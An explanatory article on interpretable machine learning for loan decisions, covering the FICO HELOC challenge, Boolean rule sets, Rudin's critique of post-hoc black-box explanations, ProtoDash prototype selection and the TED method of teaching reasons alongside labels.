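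The rules are about 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model, or about two more mistakes per 100 applicants. According to FICO, the winning team's explanations scored highest on how useful they were to a data scientist who knew the field but did not see the model's prediction, and on how quickly they could be read. The rules do well on both measures because they have only six conditions, so a reader can work out the prediction exactly and quickly. The test did not involve loan applicants, who might want something different from an explanation.

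A team from New York University came second, as NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge* reports. FICO gave a separate recognition award to a team led from Duke University, whose model was also interpretable but much larger. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe a more developed version in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. The model sorts the 23 features into ten groups, such as late payments or length of credit history. Each group has a small scoring table that produces a probability of default, and a weighted sum combines the ten probabilities into a final one. For instance, a risk score of 33 earns 1.799 points in its table. The model also satisfies FICO's monotonicity constraints, so improving a feature such as the share of accounts never paid late cannot raise the predicted risk.

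Duke's model was 73.8% accurate. In the same tests, the best opaque model reached 73.2% and IBM's method 71.1%. Results varied by about two points between test samples. Chen and colleagues object that IBM's rules leave out most of an applicant's credit history, including late payments and the age of accounts. They also argue that loan officers need a probability of default, because a yes or no cannot rank applicants by risk.

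They support the ranking point with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Duke's model scored 0.81 and IBM's 0.62. It is plausible that Duke's model scored higher, but IBM's figure looks too low. For a model that only outputs yes or no, the AUC is the average of its accuracy on the two classes. About half the people in the data defaulted, so a model that is 71% accurate should score close to 0.71.

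Duke's earlier write-up, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), makes the more general objection that rules do not suit data with many continuous features. IBM's rules put risk scores of 69 and 70 in different categories, but 70 and 90 in the same one.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke and a member of Duke's team, thinks the competition illustrates a wider mistake. According to We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, a summary of an essay on the subject, the task was to build a complicated black box and explain it, and one team broke the rules by submitting an interpretable model. FICO's own description asks only for accuracy and explainability. IBM's winning rules were not a black box either. But Chen and colleagues confirm that the vast majority of entrants did build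 a black box and then explain it.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black box models is usually unnecessary and often harmful. She writes that on structured data with meaningful features, complex models are often not significantly more accurate than simple ones. Understanding a model can even improve accuracy, because it helps people find errors in the data. She reports this from her own work on predicting failures in New York City's power grid.

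Her second argument is that an explanation used alongside a black box cannot be completely faithful to it, because an explanation that matched it everywhere could replace it. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. Even where its predictions match, it may reach them from different features. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. A second model could reproduce many of its predictions using race, and a defendant would then be told that race was the reason when the original model never used it.

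This argument applies to explanations that are themselves approximate models, including Boolean rules trained to imitate an existing classifier. It is weaker against the contrastive method, because anyone with access to the classifier can test a pertinent negative directly. Rudin's other complaint, that explanations leave out too much, does apply to the contrastive method, since one change that would reverse a decision tells us little about the rest of the model.

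IBM's toolkit offers both kinds of method. In the tutorial, a data scientist gets rule-based models to read, while the loan officer and the customer get explanations of a neural network. The tutorial's results make this split hard to justify for HELOC. Its second interpretable model, logistic rule regression, adds up weighted rules and features to give a probability. It is 72.6% accurate on the test data, which the tutorial notes is better than the neural network. The bank could therefore have given the customer reasons taken directly from a more accurate model.

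The case for post-hoc methods is stronger where no good interpretable model is available, or where an organisation has to explain a system it cannot replace. Rudin accepts that some applications might need a black box, but says she has not seen a high-stakes decision that does. In *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, she extends the claim to medical images, where her group builds interpretable neural networks. The HELOC results support her claim for credit data, but they cannot show whether it holds for images or text.

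### Explaining a "no"

A rule set's "yes" is easier to explain than its "no", because one satisfied clause is enough for a "yes", while a "no" means that every clause failed. With only two clauses, a "no" is still manageable to explain. IBM's winning rules reject anyone with a risk score below 70, so the score alone explains why the applicant above was refused. With 23 clauses, a complete explanation may have to name a different failed condition for each.

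Even a rule set with two clauses can give a counterintuitive prediction. For an applicant with 23 satisfactory accounts, a risk score of 80 and a revolving burden of 70, IBM's rules predict default because the burden is above the limit of 63. If the same applicant had only 22 satisfactory accounts, the limit would be 78 and the rules would predict repayment. The extra satisfactory account changes the prediction from repayment to default, which violates the monotonicity that FICO specified for this feature.

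A lender can make refusals easier to explain by learning rules for default instead of repayment. The toolkit's tutorial does this, because it gave slightly better accuracy, and finds that an applicant will default if either of these holds:

- a risk score of at most 75 and at most 17 satisfactory accounts
- a risk score of at most 72 and more than 17 satisfactory accounts

Now one clause explains each refusal. But the condition "more than 17 satisfactory accounts" is redundant. Missing values aside, a risk score of 72 or less always leads to a refusal, because anyone with that score and 17 or fewer satisfactory accounts meets the other clause. An applicant who reads the rule literally might think that having many good accounts counted against them.

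Hamming loss encourages this kind of redundancy. Without the extra condition, the clauses would overlap, and every reliable payer in the overlap would count as two errors instead of one. The redundant condition adds one unit of complexity but prevents this double counting. So even when the rules are the model, the rule that fired can contain a condition that made no difference to the outcome.

### Fairness and later work

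Because the full method is an integer program, users can add requirements as constraints. A later extension does this for two definitions of fairness. Equality of opportunity requires people who deserve a "yes" to have a similar chance of getting one across groups. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who deserve a "no". The variables ξᵢ already mark each positive that the rules miss, so a simple linear constraint can limit the difference in miss rates between two groups. False positives are harder to constrain because the original program counts satisfied clauses instead of wrong predictions. The light version in AIX360 has neither fairness constraint.

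Some newer methods from other researchers go beyond AND and OR to allow conditions such as "at least three of these five", which would otherwise take ten AND-clauses to write out. These methods search for good formulas by making small changes to a candidate, so, like beam search, they do not prove that the result is optimal.

The pricing idea is also used beyond prediction. DoWhy, an open-source Python library for estimating cause and effect, includes a rule-set learner that uses beam search. PyWhy's *dowhy.causal_refuters.overrule.BCS package* documents the learner and cites Dash and colleagues for the pricing problem. The learner comes from work on describing overlap in observational studies, meaning the kinds of people who appear in both the treated and the untreated group. The data offer no direct comparison for people outside that overlap, and a short rule lets a doctor see which patients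 a study's conclusions cover.

Column generation returns a single rule set, although several quite different ones may be almost equally accurate. Statisticians call a collection of near-best models a Rashomon set. A lender with the full collection could reject rule sets that penalise applicants for having an additional good account and choose from others that perform about as well. In July 2026, Rudin and three co-authors published a paper on computing Rashomon sets quickly for sparse rule sets, according to Duke University's *Cynthia D. Rudin*.

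## ProtoDash and TED: explaining by past cases and by taught reasons

ProtoDash returns real cases from the data, such as past loan applicants, and TED returns a reason of the kind an expert would give, such as "insufficient salary". A loan officer already knows how to read both. But unlike a Boolean rule set, neither method attempts to show how the model reaches its answer, so neither is guaranteed to give explanations that are faithful to the model's computation.

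### What ProtoDash optimises

ProtoDash picks a few data points, called prototypes, to represent many others, and gives each prototype a weight. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017) start from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two points are. Their experiments use the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as the points move apart.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) turns these similarities into a measure of how much two collections of points differ. Its square is the average similarity within each collection, added together, minus twice the average similarity between them. For a dataset x₁ … xₙ and prototypes z₁ … zₘ with weights w₁ … wₘ, ProtoDash minimises

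(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/n) Σⱼ wⱼ Σᵢ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ), with every wⱼ ≥ 0.

The first term does not depend on the prototypes, so this is the same as maximising the score

Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ − ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where μⱼ is the average similarity of prototype j to the dataset. A prototype adds to the score by resembling the data and subtracts from it by resembling the other prototypes. The rule against negative weights is there for the reader, since it is hard to say what a past customer with a weight of −0.3 would represent.

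### Three customers, two prototypes

Trying every possible set of prototypes would take far too long, so ProtoDash adds them one at a time. At each step it computes, for every remaining candidate,

gⱼ = μⱼ − Σᵢ wᵢ k(zⱼ, zᵢ),

which is the candidate's resemblance to the data minus the part that the current prototypes already account for. It adds the candidate with the largest g, then recalculates all the weights. It stops at a set number of prototypes, or when another one would barely improve the score.

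Suppose there are three customers. Customers 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.8, and customer 3 has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Counting each customer's similarity of 1 to itself, μ is 0.633 for customers 1 and 2 and 0.4 for customer 3. Customers 1 and 2 tie, and ProtoDash takes customer 1, with a weight of 0.633. Customer 2's g then drops to 0.633 − 0.8 × 0.633 = 0.127, because customer 2 is so similar to customer 1. Customer 3's g is 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.633 = 0.337, which is higher, so ProtoDash adds customer 3. The final weights are about 0.60 for customer 1 and 0.34 for customer 3.

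The squared MMD is now 0.040, compared with 0.110 if customers 1 and 2 had been the prototypes. The weights roughly reflect that customer 1 represents two people and customer 3 represents one, but they are not shares of the data and need not add up to 1.

ProtoDash generalises MMD-critic, a method that Kim, Khanna and Koyejo introduced in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (2016). MMD-critic gives all its prototypes equal weight, which in this example would leave a squared MMD of 0.072. Its main idea is that prototypes alone make data look tidier than they are, so it also shows "criticisms", cases that the prototypes represent badly. In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues found that prototypes and criticisms helped people understand and reason about the data. ProtoDash can also produce criticisms, by selecting the points that are farthest from its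 prototypes or have the least weight.

### A weak guarantee

Step-by-step selection works well when the score is submodular, meaning that adding a prototype to a set never raises the score more than adding it to a smaller subset of that set would. MMD-critic's score has this property for suitable kernels, but the property no longer holds when the prototypes' weights are learned.

To see why, suppose half of a bank's customers are exactly like Ann and half exactly like Ben, and Ann and Ben have a similarity of 0. A third candidate, Cal, has a similarity of 0.6 to both. ProtoDash starts with Cal, who is most similar to the customers on average, and the score is 0.18. Adding either Ann or Ben would raise the score by 0.015. Adding both raises it by 0.07, because Ann and Ben together represent the customers perfectly and Cal's weight falls to zero. The separate gains add up to 44% of the joint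 gain, whereas in a submodular problem they would add up to at least 100%.

The lowest such ratio is called γ. Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove that it always stays above zero, which makes the problem "weakly submodular", and that ProtoDash achieves at least a fraction

1 − exp(−(3c/4C)γ)

of the best possible score. Here c and C are the smallest and largest curvature of the score, which depend on how similar the candidates are to one another. If c/C and γ are both 0.5, the guarantee is only 17% of the optimum. Even if both were 1, it would be 53%. Real datasets are likely to do worse than either, because a single pair of customers with a similarity of 0.99 pushes c down to 0.01 or below.

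ProtoDash usually does much better than its guarantee. When choosing two prototypes from Ann, Ben and Cal, it picks Cal and one of the others and gets 78% of the best score. The paper also tests a slower version, ProtoGreedy, which recalculates the weights for every candidate before choosing one. ProtoGreedy has a better guarantee, 39% when γ is 0.5, but the two performed almost identically in the experiments.

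### Where the model comes in

ProtoDash can choose prototypes from a different dataset than the one they represent. When it is used to explain a decision about one loan applicant, the dataset to represent is that applicant alone, and the candidates are past applicants. The first prototype is the past applicant most similar to the current one. Later prototypes must also resemble the current applicant, but ProtoDash penalizes candidates for being similar to those it has already chosen.

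This procedure doesn't query the classifier. In the toolkit designers' loan scenario, the candidates are people the bank approved, so the model affects the prototypes only through its decisions about whom to approve. Two models that made the same decisions would lead to the same prototypes, even if one relied on debt and the other on the age of the accounts. The officer learns that the decision is consistent with past ones, which is useful, but doesn't learn why the model made it.

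Some newer methods use the model itself to measure how similar two cases are. In *This part looks alike this*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025) work with prototypes for random forests and base the distance between two cases on how the forest's trees treat them. They also object that a prototype often fails to show people which features matter. They therefore multiply each feature's importance for the case by its importance for the prototype, and highlight the features with above-average results. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, this picked out glucose, age and a score for family history. They say the approach improves users' comprehension, but their experiments measure how accurately the prototypes classify new cases, not what people understand.

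### Shoppers, digits and questionnaires

The largest test of ProtoDash used two years of data on about 80 million customers of an online retailer, about 2 million of whom belonged to its loyalty scheme. ProtoDash selected about 1.5 million ordinary customers who best represented the loyalty members. The researchers then trained a model on both groups to predict spending, and tested it on 9,878 people who joined the scheme in 2016, using data from the year before they joined. Its error was lower than that of models trained on customers chosen by rival methods or on all the data.

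A list of 1.5 million people can serve as a training set but not as an explanation, so the 100 prototypes with the highest weights are more relevant. The retailer's experts reported that 83 of them joined the loyalty scheme in 2017, which is far better than chance if joining was even roughly as rare as the 2016 figure suggests. But the prototypes as a group also visited unusually often and spent unusually heavily. The paper does not report how many future members the retailer would have found by just ranking customers on visits and spending.

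On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, each method chose 200 prototypes from 1,500 images, and a classifier gave every test image the label of its nearest prototype. When the test set had equal numbers of each digit, ProtoDash was slightly less accurate than K-medoids, a standard method that chooses central points of clusters. As the researchers increased the share of a single digit in the test set, ProtoDash became much more accurate than K-medoids.

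This shows that ProtoDash can adapt to a new population, but the comparison favours it, because ProtoDash chose its prototypes to match the test images and K-medoids did not use those images. When the test set was all 8s, ProtoDash picked almost only 8s, and a classifier whose prototypes are all 8s labels every image an 8.

The last experiment used 40 US health questionnaires. ProtoDash found ten prototypes for each and measured how well they represented the answers to the other questionnaires. Its ranking of the most important questionnaires matched a public-health expert's list more closely than the rankings of rival methods did. It also found that the questionnaire on early childhood best represented the one on income. The paper describes this as early childhood affecting income, but a resemblance between two sets of answers cannot show that one thing causes the other.

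### Optimal transport and unstable choices

*SPOT* (2021) replaces MMD with optimal transport, which measures the least total work needed to move one collection of points onto another. This makes the score submodular again, so choosing prototypes one at a time achieves at least 63% of the best score on any dataset. K-medoids is a special case of SPOT. The open-source toolkit InterpretML includes the method, as its *Prototype Selection* page shows.

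Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), who include Gurumoorthy, return to equal weights in *UniPROT*. They warn that importance scores can favour majority classes and leave minority classes with poor prototypes. ProtoDash is susceptible to this problem because μ measures resemblance to the whole dataset, and a small group contributes little to that average. A bank that uses ProtoDash to summarise its customers could get prototypes that describe the typical customer well and a small minority badly.

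*Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis* (Eckert, Ceyhan and Schenck, 2026) compares nine selection methods, including SPOT but not ProtoDash, on 15 datasets. SPOT was among the best at choosing prototypes to train classifiers, but among the worst at preserving the shape of the data, such as loops in how the points are arranged. Its choices were also unstable across overlapping training sets. Any two sets shared about 89% of their points, but on average only 7.6% of the prototypes chosen from either set were chosen from both.

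Instability matters little when the prototypes are used in a classifier, because near-identical customers are interchangeable. It matters more when a loan officer uses the prototypes to justify a decision, since a small update to the data could change which customers are selected. The tie between customers 1 and 2 shows how this could also happen with ProtoDash.

### Teaching reasons along with labels

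A supervisor trains a new loan officer by going through past applications and giving both the right decision and the reason for it. TED trains a model the same way, so each training example has features, a label and a reason. In the simplest version, TED merges each label and its reason into a single class. Hind, Wei and colleagues illustrate this in *TED* (2019) with eight cancer patients, three treatments and five reasons.

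| Patients | Treatment | Reason | Merged class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 1 | A1 |
| 3 and 4 | A | 2 | A2 |
| 5 and 6 | B | 3 | B3 |
| 7 | B | 4 | B4 |
| 8 | C | 5 | C5 |

Any ordinary classifier can now learn the five merged classes. If it predicts A2 for a new patient, TED splits that into treatment A and reason 2. TED can never return a new reason or pair treatment C with reason 1, because no such class exists. An auditor can therefore read every possible reason before anyone uses the system.

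TED's drawback is that someone has to supply the reasons. Hind and colleagues cite earlier studies in which asking for reasons added little to the time people spent labelling data. The reasons also need consistent wording, because TED would treat "insufficient salary" and "salary too low" as different classes.

### Near-perfect scores on rules

In the first two tests, the reasons came from rules. For tic-tac-toe, a program labelled all 4,520 unfinished positions with a preferred move and one of four reasons: it wins, it blocks the opponent, it creates a threat, or it takes an empty square. A small neural network trained on moves alone chose the right move 96.5% of the time. When trained on reasons as well, it got 97.4% of the moves and 96.3% of the reasons right. The gain in moves is only about four of the 452 test positions, so we can safely conclude only that adding reasons didn't make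 the moves less accurate.

The loan test used the HELOC data, which include no reasons for decisions, so the researchers took reasons from IBM's winning FICO rules. There were two for approval, one for each rule, and six for refusal, depending on which conditions the applicant failed. The rules' decisions differ from the real repayment record for about 28% of applicants. Because TED needs labels and reasons to be consistent, the researchers changed those labels to fit the rules. A random forest predicted 99.2% of the labels correctly when trained without reasons, and 99.6% of the labels and 99.4% of the reasons when trained with them.

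These figures are almost no use for judging performance in lending, because the forest was no longer predicting who repays. It was relearning a rule set with six conditions, which a bank that had the rules could apply directly. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracies may be artificially high. The need to change the labels also suggests a limit on where TED applies. A loan officer can explain a decision while making it, but it is hard to tell from an application form why a borrower later defaulted.

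### Moles and smells

Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019) tested more elaborate versions of TED on harder data in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*. One version trains a network to predict labels and reasons as two separate outputs. Another learns to place cases with similar labels or reasons close together, then gives a new case the label and reason of its nearest neighbours. This second version resembles ProtoDash, except that people's judgements help decide which cases count as similar.

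The skin-cancer data had photographs of melanomas, benign moles and another harmless growth. A person without medical expertise had sorted them by appearance into 47 groups, and these groups served as the reasons.

| Test | Labels, trained without reasons | Labels, trained with reasons | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 96.5% | 97.4% | 96.3% |
| Loans, altered labels | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
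| Skin lesions, best version for labels | 70.5% | 73.3% | 33.7% |
| Skin lesions, best version for reasons | 70.5% | 65.4% | 44.7% |

No version was best at both labels and reasons, and even the version with the best reasons got them wrong more than half the time. The labels were not much better, because about two thirds of the images showed benign moles, and a program that always answered "benign mole" would have labelled about as many images correctly as that version did. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that explanations "can be reliably taught".

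The odour data covered 476 molecules. The label was how pleasant people found the smell, and the "reasons" were 19 other ratings, such as sour, musky or burnt. With pleasantness sorted into three levels, the best version of TED was 65.2% accurate, compared with 52.2% for a random forest trained without reasons, a difference of nine molecules in a test set of 69. The same version's accuracy fell to 44.9% when it used 20 neighbours instead of one. In predicting the pleasantness score itself, a simple linear model trained without reasons had a lower error than every version of TED.

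### Noisy and missing reasons

In *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020) used rules again to test TED with reasons that are numerous, inconsistent or incomplete. They used a new rule set for HELOC and a dataset for predicting which employees might leave a company. One of them, a manager for 17 years, wrote 26 rules for the employees, with reasons such as "promotion lag" and "mid-career crisis". These concepts show an advantage of TED, because the features record only the months since the last promotion, and what counts as a lag can differ between departments.

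Accuracy depended heavily on the classifier. Random forests stayed close to 100% accurate on the loan data with more than 30 possible reasons. Support vector machines were unstable, as was LightGBM, a popular method that often does very well on such data. Adding reasons sometimes cut LightGBM's accuracy on the labels by about 40 percentage points.

To imitate human inconsistency, the researchers randomly shifted the thresholds, as if loan officers disagreed about what counts as high debt, and introduced occasional misreadings. Random forests did almost as well as a program that knew the original rules. When some examples lacked reasons, the researchers trained a model on the complete examples to guess the missing reasons from the features and labels. Accuracy fell only slightly when 90% of the reasons were missing.

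That last result would make TED much less work to use, but it probably depends on how simple the rules were. Hind, Wei and Zhang point out that a model does not need many examples to learn a logical rule. In adding noise, they also assumed that everyone applies the same rules a little differently. Real loan officers might weigh different things, or decide on instinct and write down a respectable reason afterwards. The researchers left the study of reasons written by people to future work.

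### Whose reason is it?

Even a model that predicted every reason correctly might not have used those reasons to reach its decisions. TED learns to predict what an expert would say, and it can use any feature that helps. Suppose experts rejected some applicants for "insufficient job stability", and most of those applicants lived in the same few districts. A model could learn to predict both the rejection and the reason from the address. It would often give the expert's reason correctly without using any information about the applicant's employment.

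In the 2019 *TED* paper, Hind and colleagues accept that the method does not examine the model's reasoning. They write that it "seeks to replicate the reasoning process of a human domain user", and they recommend that people who build models use methods that look inside them. This is reasonable for a loan officer, who wants a reason in familiar terms and can check it against the application. It is less convincing for the paper's other intended audiences, including regulators and rejected applicants. Both may need to know whether the model treated people fairly, and an acceptable reason can hide unfair treatment.

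TED's developers also suggest that it may reduce bias, because experts will find a biased decision harder to justify. That may be true of some experts, but an expert who gives a plausible excuse for a biased decision trains the model to reproduce both the decision and the excuse.

Arya and colleagues call TED "self-explaining", a term they use for models that generate explanations but may not be interpretable themselves. For example, a random forest trained with TED gives the kinds of reasons it was taught, but is no easier to interpret than any other random forest. The toolkit's code nevertheless groups TED with directly interpretable methods such as Boolean rules.

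A bank could test individual reasons by changing the input. If the model still outputs "insufficient salary" after the bank raises the salary on the application far above its usual requirement, the reason did not depend on the salary. The TED experiments did not include a test like this. A reason counted as correct if it matched the one in the data.
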